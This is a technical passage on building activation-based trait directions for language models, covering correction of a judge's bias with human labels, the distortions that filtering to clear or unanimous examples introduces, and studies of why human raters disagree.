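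Human labels on a random sample of the responses can correct a judge's bias without anyone having to identify it. Let $\tilde y$ be the judge's label on all $N$ responses and $y$ the human label on a random subsample of $n$. The corrected estimate of the covariance is

$$\hat C = \operatorname{Cov}_N(\tilde y, a) + \operatorname{Cov}_n(y - \tilde y,\, a)$$

The first term is the judge's direction, estimated from a large amount of data. The second term estimates how much that direction differs from the one human labels would give. On average, the judge's contributions to the two terms cancel and leave $\operatorname{Cov}(y,a)$, which is proportional to the difference of means under human labels.

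This is a form of prediction-powered inference, which combines many model predictions with a few trusted labels. None of the trait-direction pipelines described earlier includes such a correction, so what follows is derived rather than measured.

The correction removes bias but adds sampling error, because the second term rests on few responses. With balanced labels, a very large $N$ and equally variable activations in disputed and undisputed cases, its variance is $2(1-\kappa)$ times that of using the human labels alone, where $\kappa$ is the agreement between judge and people. Below a kappa of 0.5, the researcher would do better to ignore the judge. A weight $\lambda$ on the judge's labels avoids this loss:

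$$\hat C_\lambda = \lambda\operatorname{Cov}_N(\tilde y, a) + \operatorname{Cov}_n(y - \lambda\tilde y,\, a)$$

The best weight is $\lambda = \kappa$, which reduces the variance to $1-\kappa^2$ times that of the human labels alone.

If the human raters make no errors, the judge with the 27-degree tilt agrees with them at a kappa of 0.70. The weighted correction then makes each human label as useful as about two without it. The table assumes $c = 20$, as in earlier examples, and gives the cosine with the direction that unlimited human labels would produce. With unlimited responses and no correction, the judge's direction has a cosine of 0.89.

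| Human labels per class | Human labels only | Judge plus weighted correction |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 250 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

With fewer than about 40 human labels per class, the uncorrected judge is more accurate than the corrected estimate. The gain from adding the judge's labels also depends heavily on kappa. At the kappas of 0.33 to 0.44 that Huang and colleagues found between people and judges on flattery, adding the judge's labels would help only as much as collecting 12–24% more human labels.

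Human raters have to label a random sample, or one drawn with known probabilities that the researcher can correct for. If they label only the responses on which two judges disagree, the researcher will miss the errors that both judges make. In the study of AI tutors, the researchers also checked 100 replies on which both judges agreed, and found 10 sycophantic ones that both had missed.

The correction replaces the judge's standard with that of the raters who label the sample. If those raters mean different things by "wisdom", the corrected direction is a weighted average of their meanings, just as it would be if they had labelled every response.

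## What happens when only the clearest examples are kept

Leaving out contested responses is easier than correcting a judge with human labels. It makes the remaining labels more accurate and the trait direction longer, and it works well if raters disagree because of mistakes or weak examples. But the clearest examples give a blended direction if raters mean different things by the trait, and a narrow one if only blatant cases are easy to recognise. In both cases, filtering removes the responses that could have revealed the problem.

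### Thresholds, unanimity and slices

A threshold filter keeps responses whose scores fall on the right side of a cut-off. The usual cut-off of 50 out of 100, which Subbiah and colleagues applied to 5,000 responses per trait, is lenient because responses scoring 49 and 51 fall on opposite sides of it. *The Assistant Axis* was stricter and required a 50-point gap within each pair.

Even a lenient cut-off can discard most of the data. For evil, Moskvoretskii and colleagues report pass rates of 72% in the description format, 28% in narration and 14% in dialogue. A low pass rate doesn't show that the trait is contested, because a continuation can also fail by being incoherent or by not acting out the trait. Models often fail in both ways early in training, and the researchers consider the filter essential at that stage.

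Vectors from checkpoints with low pass rates could steer as strongly as later ones. In Apertus, the humour vector steered fairly well although few humorous continuations passed until late in training. But a vector can steer well and still cover only part of a trait. In the texts used to compute the vectors, few sycophantic continuations validated someone's emotions, and few evil ones involved wounded pride or a moral cause. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute this partly to their prompts. They did not sort the discarded texts in the same way, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

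A unanimity rule keeps only the responses on which every rater agrees. In UPHELD, all five annotators agreed on about a quarter of the items, so the rule would discard the other three quarters. *CLAIM* used a looser rule that required most annotators to agree.

Researchers can also keep only the highest and lowest scores, such as the top and bottom tenth. Jisun's empathy directions come close to this, since level 2 replies served as positives and level 1 replies were left out. Psychologists have compared such extreme groups for more than a century. In *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005) cite an early case from 1900, when Alfred Binet compared the five most intelligent children in a class of 32 with the six least intelligent.

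### What filtering gains

If trait scores follow a normal distribution and a researcher keeps a share $q$ at each end, the two groups' average scores differ by

$$d = \frac{2\,\varphi(z_q)}{q}$$

standard deviations, where $z_q$ is the cut-off for the top share $q$ and $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve there. For a median split, which puts half of the responses on each side, $d$ is 1.60. For the top and bottom tenth it is 3.51. If activations change in proportion to the score, the second vector is 2.2 times as long and points the same way.

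Keeping only the clearest examples also reduces the share of wrong labels. Suppose half of the variance in the scores comes from the trait and half from random error. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* found about this reliability for single raters. If a label is wrong when the response's true trait strength lies on the other side of the median, the share of wrong labels is $q/2$, or 25% for a median split and 5% for the outer tenths. In simulations for *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025), such errors shrank the differences between groups on other measures, just as random label errors shorten a direction.

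The drawback is that fewer responses remain. The table compares rules for 200 scored responses, with $c = 20$ for the median split. The method in the last row, described below, uses every response and its exact score.

| Responses kept | Number per side | Gap in average score | Wrong labels | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above and below the median | 100 | 1.60 | 25% | 0.91 |
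| Top and bottom third | 67 | 2.18 | 17% | 0.93 |
| Top and bottom quarter | 50 | 2.54 | 12.5% | 0.93 |
| Top and bottom tenth | 20 | 3.51 | 5% | 0.91 |
| All, with graded scores | – | – | – | 0.94 |

When the pool of responses is fixed, keeping only the top and bottom tenths works no better than splitting at the median, because the longer vector only offsets the loss of responses. Keeping the top and bottom quarters or thirds works slightly better. This matches an old result reviewed by Preacher and colleagues, the "twenty-seven per cent rule", under which comparing two extreme groups has the most statistical power when each contains about 27% of the cases.

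The top and bottom tenths do better only if the researcher can score many more responses. With 100 responses in each tenth, their cosine rises to 0.98, but this requires scoring 1,000 responses, and a median split of all 1,000 also gives 0.98.

Keeping only the clearest examples doesn't reduce a judge's bias either. If trait and length are normally distributed, the length-biased judge from earlier examples produces the same 27-degree tilt whatever fraction of the examples is kept. The top tenth is clearer only by the judge's own standard, which includes length.

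### Unanimity between raters who mean different things

Suppose one rater calls a response "wise" if it looks behind the question (A), and another if it gives sound, prompt advice (B), as in the opening example. A is true of half of the responses, and so is B, independently of A.

| | Has B | Lacks B |
|---|---|---|
| Has A | 25%, kept as wise | 25%, dropped |
| Lacks A | 25%, dropped | 25%, kept as not wise |

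The raters agree on half of the responses, which is no better than chance, so their kappa is 0. A unanimity rule keeps only that half. The positive examples it keeps have both properties and the negative ones have neither, so the direction is $u_A + u_B$, where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the shifts in activation that the two properties cause. The moving-in reply has A but arguably lacks B, so the rule excludes it.

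Scoring each response by the share of raters who called it wise gives the same direction with the same precision, because the contested responses get exactly the average score and have no influence. If a researcher wants only the blend, dropping them costs nothing. But in the remaining data A and B always occur together, so no analysis can separate them. The dropped responses could have done so. Subtracting the mean activation of those with only B from the mean of those with only A gives $u_A - u_B$, and then

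$$u_A = \tfrac12\big[(u_A + u_B) + (u_A - u_B)\big]$$

The filter also makes the labels look uncontroversial. Kappa rises from 0 to 1, although neither rater has changed any ratings. Anyone who sees only the filtered dataset cannot tell that "wise" had two meanings.

In larger panels, a unanimity rule can give a single dissenter as much influence on the direction as all the other raters combined. If four raters use sense A and one uses sense B, a majority vote ignores the dissenter. A unanimity rule keeps only responses with both properties or neither, so the direction is an equal blend of the two.

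### A cue that makes raters agree

Filtering can also narrow a trait when everyone agrees on what it means. Suppose 100 responses are manipulative and 100 are not, and half of each group are rude. Raters always recognise rude manipulation and never flag a response that isn't manipulative, but each rater recognises polite manipulation only 70% of the time, independently of the others. Rudeness and manipulation shift the activation equally far in perpendicular directions. With correct labels, rudeness would be equally common in both groups and would cancel out.

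| Rule | Polite cases among the positives | Tilt towards rudeness |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 41% | 10° |
| Majority of three | 44% | 7° |
| Majority of five | 46% | 5° |
| Unanimity of three | 26% | 14° |
| Unanimity of five | 14% | 20° |

Adding raters makes a majority vote more accurate, but it makes a unanimity rule less accurate because each added rater might miss a politely manipulative response, and one miss excludes it. The remaining positive examples are mostly obvious ones, which tend to be rude, so the extracted direction partly represents rudeness even though no rater confused it with manipulation.

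Consider a detector that uses the last row's direction, with its threshold halfway between the two labelled means. It would place polite manipulation 0.24 above the threshold and rude manipulation 0.58 above it, on a scale where manipulation moves the activation by 1. Real activations also vary for other reasons, so the detector would miss polite manipulation more often than rude manipulation. Testing it on unanimous examples would hardly reveal this, because only 14% of the positives would be polite.

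Whether keeping only the clearest examples skews the sample depends on what makes the other examples hard to judge. If polite and rude manipulation were equally easy to miss, requiring unanimous ratings would drop both at the same rate and would not skew the sample toward either. Researchers can check for skew by comparing the discarded responses with the ones they kept.

### Agreement on extreme pairs

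Researchers also often use clear examples to validate a judge. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, for example, paired texts scored below 20 with texts scored above 70. For evil, one person agreed with the judge on 28 of 30 pairs (93%) and the other on 29 of 30 (97%). Agreement was lowest for humour, at 26 of 30 (87%) and 79 of 92 (86%).

A judge can agree well with a person on extreme pairs of responses and still agree poorly on the rest. Suppose the judge's scores and the person's impressions both follow normal distributions and have a correlation of only 0.5. The next table shows how often the two would put a pair of responses in the same order.

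| How the researcher chooses the pair | Same order |
|---|---|
| One from the judge's top tenth, one from its bottom tenth | 92% |
| Two at random | 67% |
| Two from the middle fifth of the judge's scores | 53% |

Agreement of 95%, the average for evil, would require a correlation of about 0.57. Even the manipulation judge in *CogManip*, whose correlation was 0.46, would agree with people on about 90% of extreme pairs.

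These figures assume that scores below 20 and above 70 correspond to the bottom and top tenths. If nearly all of the judge's scores lie near the ends of the scale, extreme pairs are typical and the human check is more informative. That may be true of texts from prompts as blunt as those for evil. For a trait like wisdom, where many responses would probably get middling scores, agreement on extreme pairs would be weak evidence that the judge is reliable.

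### Extreme groups in psychology

Preacher and colleagues warn psychologists that comparing extreme groups usually inflates standardised measures of a relationship, such as correlations, in the same way. If a detector's output has a correlation of 0.5 with the trait score over all responses, the correlation rises to 0.72 when only the top and bottom tenths of trait scores are kept. The slope in its original units doesn't change if the relationship is linear. Extreme examples can therefore give the right trait direction but make it look like a better detector than it is.

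If the relationship isn't linear, the direction may also be wrong for middling examples, and data from the extreme groups alone couldn't show this. The earlier example in which mild and strong sycophancy differed in kind would be such a case.

Keeping only the extreme scores spreads the true scores further apart, which raises the reliability coefficient without making any individual score more accurate. Preacher and colleagues tested a common defence of this practice, that middling scores are unreliable, on a hypothetical 15-item questionnaire. Reliability was 0.42 in the middle half of the distribution and 0.35 in each outer quarter, so the middle was slightly more reliable. For the two outer quarters combined, it was 0.88, compared with 0.81 for everyone. Unlike the questionnaire's scores, a model judge's scores may be noisiest in the middle, but a higher coefficient after filtering would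 not prove it.

The extreme groups also change when the measurement is repeated. In a simulation where two measurements of the same people correlated at 0.8, only 69% of those in the top or bottom quarter the first time were in the same quarter the second time. Similarly, a researcher who ran an inconsistent judge twice would keep a different set of "clearest" responses each time.

Studying only extreme groups saves money when the first measurement is cheap and the second is expensive. A psychologist might give a short questionnaire to thousands of people and invite only the highest and lowest scorers to the laboratory. With trait directions based on human ratings, the ratings are expensive and computing an activation costs almost nothing, so discarding a rated response wastes the money spent on rating it.

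Preacher (2015), in *Extreme Groups Designs*, calls discarding the middle of data already collected "post hoc subgrouping" and says it has the disadvantages of extreme groups without the advantages. For a trait direction, that criticism is right if the alternative is to use every score, but slightly too harsh if the alternative is a median split, since keeping the outer quarters gave a better cosine in the earlier table.

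### Filtered examples and ordinary tasks

Vectors built from filtered examples often weaken on other tasks. Subbiah and colleagues extracted vectors for 36 writing styles from answers to short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, then used them to steer summaries and emails. Many styles became weaker, more often in summaries than in emails. Second-person narration and headed sections transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became much stronger. The researchers warn that vectors may also be unreliable for monitoring text unlike the text used to extract them.

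The experiment doesn't show that filtering caused the weakening. GPT-4.1-mini scored the short answers, while GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails, so the task and the judge changed together. There were also no vectors from unfiltered examples for comparison. Most of the styles were descriptive, such as bullet points and rhyme, rather than evaluative. A fairer test would extract one vector from the filtered examples and another from all of them, then have the same judge score both on the same task.

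Jamison and Gurevych (2015) made that kind of comparison for language annotation in *Noise or additional information?*, although with classifiers instead of trait directions. For five tasks, they trained classifiers either on all the items or only on those with higher agreement among annotators. They tested each classifier on all test items and separately on those with low agreement. The table covers four of the tasks. It gives correlations for bias and sadness, and F1, a measure of accuracy, for the other two. In each cell, the first figure is for all test items and the second is for those with low agreement.

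| Task | Trained on all items | Mild filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in political blogs | 0.24, 0.14 | 0.23, 0.21 | 0.14, 0.01 |
| Sadness of headlines | 0.45, 0.12 | 0.45, 0.27 | 0.33, 0.06 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.51, 0.33 | 0.54, 0.36 | 0.50, 0.30 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 0.79, 0.37 | 0.81, 0.38 | 0.77, 0.31 |

Mild filtering helped on these four tasks, though sometimes only on the low-agreement items. It didn't help on the fifth, which was to check whether a program had correctly reduced words to their stems. Strict filtering did worse than no filtering on the same four tasks, most clearly on bias and sadness, the two that depend most on a reader's judgement.

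Jamison and Gurevych attribute the harm from strict filtering to a shortage of training data. It could also come from the narrowing described above, and training on a random sample of the same size would have separated the two explanations. The gain on low-agreement items is less surprising given that the "correct" answer for most tasks was the average or majority of the annotators' labels. The gain shows that the classifier came closer to the average view, which may not match any annotator's view of a contested item. The sadness result also rests on only 20 low-agreement headlines.

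It is therefore reasonable to filter out obvious failures, such as incoherent or off-topic text, but the case for a strict filter is weak, particularly for evaluative traits.

### Using the whole range

Researchers can avoid choosing a cut-off by using the scores themselves. Regressing each coordinate of the activation on the score gives

$$v_s = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)\,a_i}{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}$$

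where $s_i$ is the score of response $i$ and $\bar s$ is the average. Responses far from the average count for most, as in a sliced dataset, but those nearer the middle still contribute. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, 127 graded responses give the same accuracy as 200 in a median split. If people use the scale differently, researchers should first rescale each rater's scores, as *CogManip* did.

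In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) used graded scores for the Big Five personality traits. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, which gave every character a score on each trait. They prompted the model with the characters' self-descriptions, recorded its activations, and used linear regression to predict the scores from those activations. The resulting directions separated adjectives associated with the high and low ends of each trait. Steering with these directions reliably changed which statements the model chose from a list, but had limited influence on open-ended text.

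Frising and Balcells's regression predicts the score from the activation, so its weights also depend on how the activations vary, and it can give a different direction from $v_s$. They also averaged the activations of characters with the same score before fitting. A ten-item scale has only 41 possible totals, so each regression had at most 41 points in 8,192 dimensions, where many directions fit equally well. They did not compare their directions with ones from high and low scorers alone, so they did not test whether grading helped. They also could not test its effect on disagreement, because the model supplied all the scores.

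When labels are yes or no, the share of raters who say yes can serve as the score. This also weights responses by agreement. With five raters, a unanimous response counts five times as much as a three-to-two split. In the example of polite manipulation, the tilt would stay at 10 degrees however many raters took part. That is better than keeping only unanimous responses but worse than a majority vote, which does well there because most raters recognise the polite cases. Jamison and Gurevych tried similar weights and found no systematic benefit over averages and majority votes. Most of their classifiers were more complex than a difference of means, so the result is more a reason for caution than a direct test of this method.

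Examples from the middle of the scale are useful for testing, whichever examples a researcher uses for extraction. To test a judge, the researcher can choose pairs from the whole range and report agreement separately for pairs with close scores and pairs with distant scores. To test a direction, the researcher can check where the mean activation of the contested responses lies. If these responses are only weaker examples of the trait, their mean should lie close to the line between the means of the clear positives and the clear negatives. In the manipulation example, the contested responses are all polite, so their mean would lie well to the polite side of that line.

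This check would miss the two senses of "wise", because responses with only A and responses with only B average out to the midpoint of the line. Researchers can find the two senses only if they know which rater said yes to each contested response, so they need to store the individual labels along with the responses they leave out.

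## Evidence on whether disagreement is error or a difference in values

Raters agree with their own earlier labels more often than with other people's, so not all of their disagreement is accidental. But in two retest studies they contradicted themselves on about a quarter of items, so a good part of the disagreement is slips or indecision. Detailed guidelines can remove most of the disagreement, though perhaps only by telling raters whose standard to apply. Nearly all of this evidence comes from studies of hate speech, offensive language and moral judgements, so applying it to wisdom or manipulation in a chatbot's replies is an inference.

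### Three readings of the same labels

People who think disagreement is mostly error treat a label as a measurement of something real, so they collect several labels for each item and merge them, usually by majority vote, to recover the truth. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) calls this the longstanding paradigm of data labelling. Its defenders can point out that crowdworkers get tired, skim and sometimes click at random, and that experts also disagree about matters of fact. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) cites a kappa of only 0.25 for grading slides of ovarian cancer, and nobody attributes that disagreement to differences in pathologists' values. On this view, some raters will miss that a reply is manipulative, but a large enough group of independent raters will mostly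 get it right.

On the vagueness reading, raters are careful but don't know exactly what the researcher is asking. Someone who gets only the word "evasive" has to decide whether it covers the moving-in reply, which makes no recommendation but suggests how to reach a decision. Two raters with the same values can decide differently. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes a prescriptive approach, in which detailed guidelines state one belief and raters apply it. Any disagreement then means that a rater misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. Raters seem to want this guidance. In a survey that Fleisig and colleagues cite, over half of crowdworkers asked for more context on confusing tasks, and over two thirds thought that knowing the purpose of the labels would help.

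Perspectivists hold that competent raters who understand the question can still apply different standards, and that merging their labels discards information. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses "variation" rather than "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. Basile and colleagues distinguish weak from strong perspectivism. In the weak version, researchers gather many labels or opinions on each item but then reduce them to one label, for instance by a vote or in a meeting. In the strong version, they keep all the labels when they train and test the model.

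The simplest strong perspectivist method that Basile and colleagues describe copies each item once for every label it received. When the trait direction is computed as a difference of means, copying produces the same blended direction as averaging the labels. To keep the perspectives separate, researchers also have to record who gave each label.

Fleisig and colleagues support perspectivism but list several difficulties with it. A rater far from the average is statistically biased, but if that rater belongs to an affected community and knows more than the others, the average may be the prejudiced view. Such a rater is hard to distinguish from a careless one. Most perspectivist papers still test their models against majority labels. Researchers also rarely say which disagreements they would accept. A painting of a bird can reasonably be labelled "painting" or "bird" but not "cat", and researchers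 often don't state the equivalent limits for a concept like toxicity.

### What each reading predicts

| Test | Mostly error | Vague description | Different standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same rater labels twice | Matches themselves no better than others | Matches themselves better, if they settle the vagueness the same way each time | Matches themselves better |
| Predicting a rater from their other labels | No gain over the text alone | Some gain | Clear gain |
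| Adding demographics or stated values | No gain | Little gain | Relevant values help, and demographics may |
| Discussion or a sharper rubric | Helps only by making raters more careful | Removes most disagreement, and raters accept the result | Disagreement survives, or raters comply without changing their minds |

The first two tests can show that disagreement isn't all random error, but they can't distinguish vagueness from a difference in standards, because a rater may interpret a vague word in the same personal way every time.

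### Labelling the same texts twice

Suppose every rater slips at random at rate $r$, positive and negative labels are equally common, and two raters would agree at a kappa of $\kappa^*$ if neither slipped. Their agreement with themselves and with each other is then

$$\kappa_{\text{self}} = (1-2r)^2, \qquad \kappa_{\text{others}} = (1-2r)^2\,\kappa^*$$

Dividing the second by the first gives $\kappa^*$. If slips were the only cause of disagreement, $\kappa^*$ would be 1 and the two kappas would be equal.

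Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, had 22 bilingual raters label 96 texts as hateful or not, then label them again at least two weeks later. Kappa was 0.49 between a rater's two passes and 0.29 between raters. Dividing 0.29 by 0.49 gives a $\kappa^*$ of about 0.59, which estimates how much raters would agree if each labeled consistently. By this estimate, raters' inconsistency accounts for roughly two fifths of the gap between 0.29 and perfect agreement, and stable differences between raters account for the rest.

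Changes in the majority vote also suggest that slips alone do not explain the disagreement. A self-kappa of 0.49 implies a slip rate of 15%. If 22 raters shared one standard and each slipped at that rate on every text, their majority would almost never change, but it changed on 11.6% of texts. The raters must have been split closely enough on those texts for a few changed labels to reverse the vote.

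Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, repeated the exercise with 16 raters on four tasks, each with 50 items on which earlier raters had disagreed. Raters matched their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and each other's 66.7% of the time. For offensive language, the figures were 74.4% and 68.3%. If the two labels were equally common in that task, $\kappa^*$ is 0.75 and slips account for about three fifths of the gap between observed and perfect agreement. Both estimates count a real change of mind as a slip. They also understate slips if raters remembered their first answers.

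Comparing how often raters agree with themselves and with each other can't yet show why they disagree about an individual item. *Consistency is Key* proposes that an item is subjective if raters are consistent with themselves but not with each other, and ambiguous or difficult if they are consistent with neither. To test this, two researchers read the items and classified each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.02 to 0.47, and their classifications were not significantly related to the raters' consistency. The two social tasks, offence and sentiment, also looked no more subjective than the two linguistic ones. So neither reading a text carefully nor knowing the type of task reliably shows why people disagree about it.

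Better working conditions might prevent many slips. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran mention another study in which experts labelled abusive language under closer supervision, and their repeated labels agreed with a kappa of 0.89. But people also change their answers to moral questions that they appear to take seriously. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between patients described by features such as years of life gained and years spent waiting. When a controversial choice was repeated, people changed their answer 10–18% of the time on average. This instability was associated with longer response times and greater difficulty, which suggests indecision more than carelessness.

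Judgements of sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether it is right to harm one person to save others, shift about as much. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) had people judge the same acts three times, six to eight days apart. The correlation between the first two rounds was 0.66, according to a summary of the results by Imperfect Cognitions, *how stable are moral judgments* (2022). On average, 14% of judgements changed in substance, for example from approving of an act to not approving of it. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that people changing their minds for reasons could not easily explain such changes. This suggests that even sincere moral labels are quite noisy.

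For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's second scores did with their own first scores. This fits the view that disagreement is error, since the second pass seems to have corrected mistakes in the first. However, part of the improvement in agreement is a selection effect. The researchers had included texts because their first scores were far apart, and extreme differences tend to shrink on any second measurement.

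A rater's threshold can also move between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged a figure of speech in research papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels. On hidden repeats, one annotator kept 61 of 80 labels and the other kept 67. One annotator called 5.6% of recent items annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with no trend within either batch. This annotator labelled the batches on different days and may have been stricter on one day than the other. In a comparison of two raters, a shift like this would look like a difference of degree between them.

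Error and stable differences can occur in the same dataset. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports on political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. In every batch, annotators disagreed most often over whether a text was negative or neutral, which the paper attributes to how indirectly Setswana speakers express criticism. In the later batches, confusion rose between all the labels. The paper attributes this rise to poor scheduling and to annotators who had started labelling without much thought. A general rise in disagreement is therefore a useful warning of careless work, while persistent confusion between two particular labels is worth investigating.

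### Predicting a rater from their other labels

If a rater has a stable standard, a model that has seen some of their labels should predict the rest better than one that has seen only the texts. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* on 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people in the United States. The ratings covered intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of conversations with chatbots. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating from the text alone, from the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an ID number. The ID only identifies which ratings came from the same person.

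When a model predicted how raters it had already seen would rate new texts, demographics improved the predictions a little and rater IDs improved them much more. Using both was no better than using IDs alone. IDs also brought the predicted spread of ratings closer to the real spread on contested texts. Individual raters therefore have habits that a model can learn, and random error can't explain these habits.

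Those habits needn't reflect values, since someone who gives politeness a 4 whenever they are unsure is predictable too. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) offers a way to separate strictness from deeper differences. It uses 35,108 tweets for which 23 trained annotators marked a virtue, a vice or neither on each of five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity). It compares how well three models predict individual labels, measured by macro F1, which averages the F1 score over the classes so that rare ones count equally.

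| What the model learns about each annotator | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.6 |
| A constant for each label | 66.8 |
| Separate weights on features of the text | 72.8 |

The constants capture how readily an annotator uses each label, which is a difference of degree. The separate weights also let annotators respond to different things in a tweet, as they would if they understood "purity" in different senses. The weights accounted for more of the improvement than the constants, and the total gain was greatest for authority and purity, two of the three foundations on which annotators agreed least. This is some of the best evidence for the perspectivist reading, but it isn't conclusive. Groups of annotators had labelled separate sets of tweets, so the weights could partly reflect what a group was shown or how it was trained.

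Knowing who the rater is doesn't always help much in predicting their judgment. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2022) studied 210,000 verdicts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and commenters say whether they were in the wrong. A model given the commenter's ID predicted 85.1% of verdicts correctly when both the conflict and the commenter had appeared in training. With unfamiliar commenters, whose IDs carried no information, it still reached 84.3%. With unfamiliar conflicts, every model fell to between 66.5% and 69.6%. If the test data had the same balance as the full set, always answering "not in the wrong" would be right about 71% of the time, although the models had better F1 scores than that baseline.

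So the models relied mostly on what other people had said about the same conflict. This suggests that moral verdicts have a large shared component. But commenters on a public forum can read earlier verdicts and choose which posts to answer, so they probably agree more than raters working alone would.

### Demographics and stated values

Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic attributes improved their model's predictions mostly by identifying individual raters. When they tested the model on raters it had never seen, adding age, gender, race and education to the text barely helped. Among raters it had seen, predictions improved mainly for people whose combination of the four attributes was unique in the test set, which allowed the model to identify them individually, and improved little for people with common combinations. The researchers conclude that the model had learned how particular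 people rate and very little about how groups rate.

Other studies found partly different results. Orlikowski and colleagues discuss an earlier study of hate speech by Fleisig and colleagues, in which demographics improved predictions and ID numbers made them worse. Race was an important predictor, but gender and education were not. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) reports that people's answers to questions about hateful content varied systematically with age and personality. It also notes that these patterns don't directly show how people's beliefs about hate speech differ.

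A difference in ratings between demographic groups can be a sign of error. Röttger and colleagues cite a finding that annotators who aren't Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Some may have stricter standards, but others may have misread an ordinary phrase in a dialect they don't know.

Stated opinions are more direct evidence of values, and they seem to predict labels better. In the earlier hate-speech study, knowing whether a rater thought toxic content online was a problem helped a great deal. A study of sexism that Orlikowski and colleagues cite also found that attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics. A comparable test for wisdom would be to ask raters beforehand whether an adviser should answer a direct question directly, then check whether their answers predict how they label responses like the moving-in reply.

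### Discussion and detailed guidelines

In the clearest experiment on rubrics, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three equal groups, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
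| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines closed about 70% of the gap to perfect agreement. Extra care alone is unlikely to have such a large effect, so the result is evidence against the view that the disagreement was error. The short definition didn't improve agreement, and the two groups with low agreement didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. Röttger and colleagues infer that people who get only a definition fall back on their own views. A one-sentence trait description in a judge's prompt may leave human raters just as free to apply theirs.

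Discussion without detailed guidelines seems to resolve less disagreement. For the hate-speech dataset in *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021), annotators with short guidelines met online at least twice per language to discuss borderline cases, but often still could not agree. The organisers observed this without a comparison group, but it fits the perspectivist reading better than the other two.

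### Consistent raters can be consistently wrong

The retest and prediction studies separate stable differences from random ones, but a stable difference can still be a mistake, so consistency alone doesn't make a standard worth keeping. A judge that gives replies higher scores just for being long would pass both tests. One of the model judges that Tiwari studied almost never changed its scores between runs and was more consistent than any of the human raters in the retests, but its scores matched people's scores poorly.

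Perspectivists can reply that consistency is necessary but not sufficient. Fleisig and colleagues suggest including items on which no reasonable disagreement is possible, so that researchers can exclude raters who fail them without excluding anyone for being in a minority. Researchers can also ask raters for their reasons, and the two datasets that *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) analyses include a written explanation for every judgement. Asking a rater why they called the moving-in reply wise might reveal that they missed that the woman has to answer tonight. The label was an error if they then change it, but it reflects their standard if they knew about the deadline and still think she should take her time.

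To apply the same test to a hidden bias, a researcher could show raters that they label longer replies as wise and ask whether they stand by that. Raters who think wise advice has to be thorough might say yes, while those who didn't know length was affecting them would probably want to correct their labels. None of the studies above ran this test, so the stable differences they found are an upper limit on differences in values.

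The objection also applies to majorities. Basile and colleagues point out that most raters can get a complex item wrong, and the experts can be in the minority. In that case, a majority vote makes the wrong answer look more certain.

### A rubric can take sides

High agreement under a rubric doesn't show that raters agree about the trait. Röttger and colleagues asked one group what they personally felt about a post and another whether it met the guidelines. The second group could apply the guidelines accurately while thinking them mistaken. Because each person answered only one of these questions, the experiment can't show whether the guidelines clarified people's views or overrode them.

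Researchers sometimes require annotators to reach a set level of agreement before labelling the real data. For *HateDay* (2024), annotators who had to follow strict guidelines labelled practice sets of 100 posts until Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.7. As with other trained raters, an alpha reached this way is little evidence of whether people shared the definition beforehand.

If a rubric defines "evasive" as making no recommendation, raters will agree almost perfectly that the moving-in reply is evasive, even if some think it was the wisest thing to say. The direction extracted from their labels will represent replies without recommendations. Fleisig and colleagues describe a related experiment in which people were less willing to say that a rule had been broken than that the features it prohibits were present. Raters using a rubric of factual features could therefore label more responses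 as manipulative than they would if asked for an overall judgment.

Röttger and colleagues accept that someone has to choose which belief the guidelines encode, and that this choice can disregard minority views. They argue that written guidelines at least make the choice visible, so others can challenge it. Taking a majority vote also sets a standard, but nobody has to write it down or defend it. This is a good argument for stating the standard openly, but it doesn't show that the chosen standard is right.

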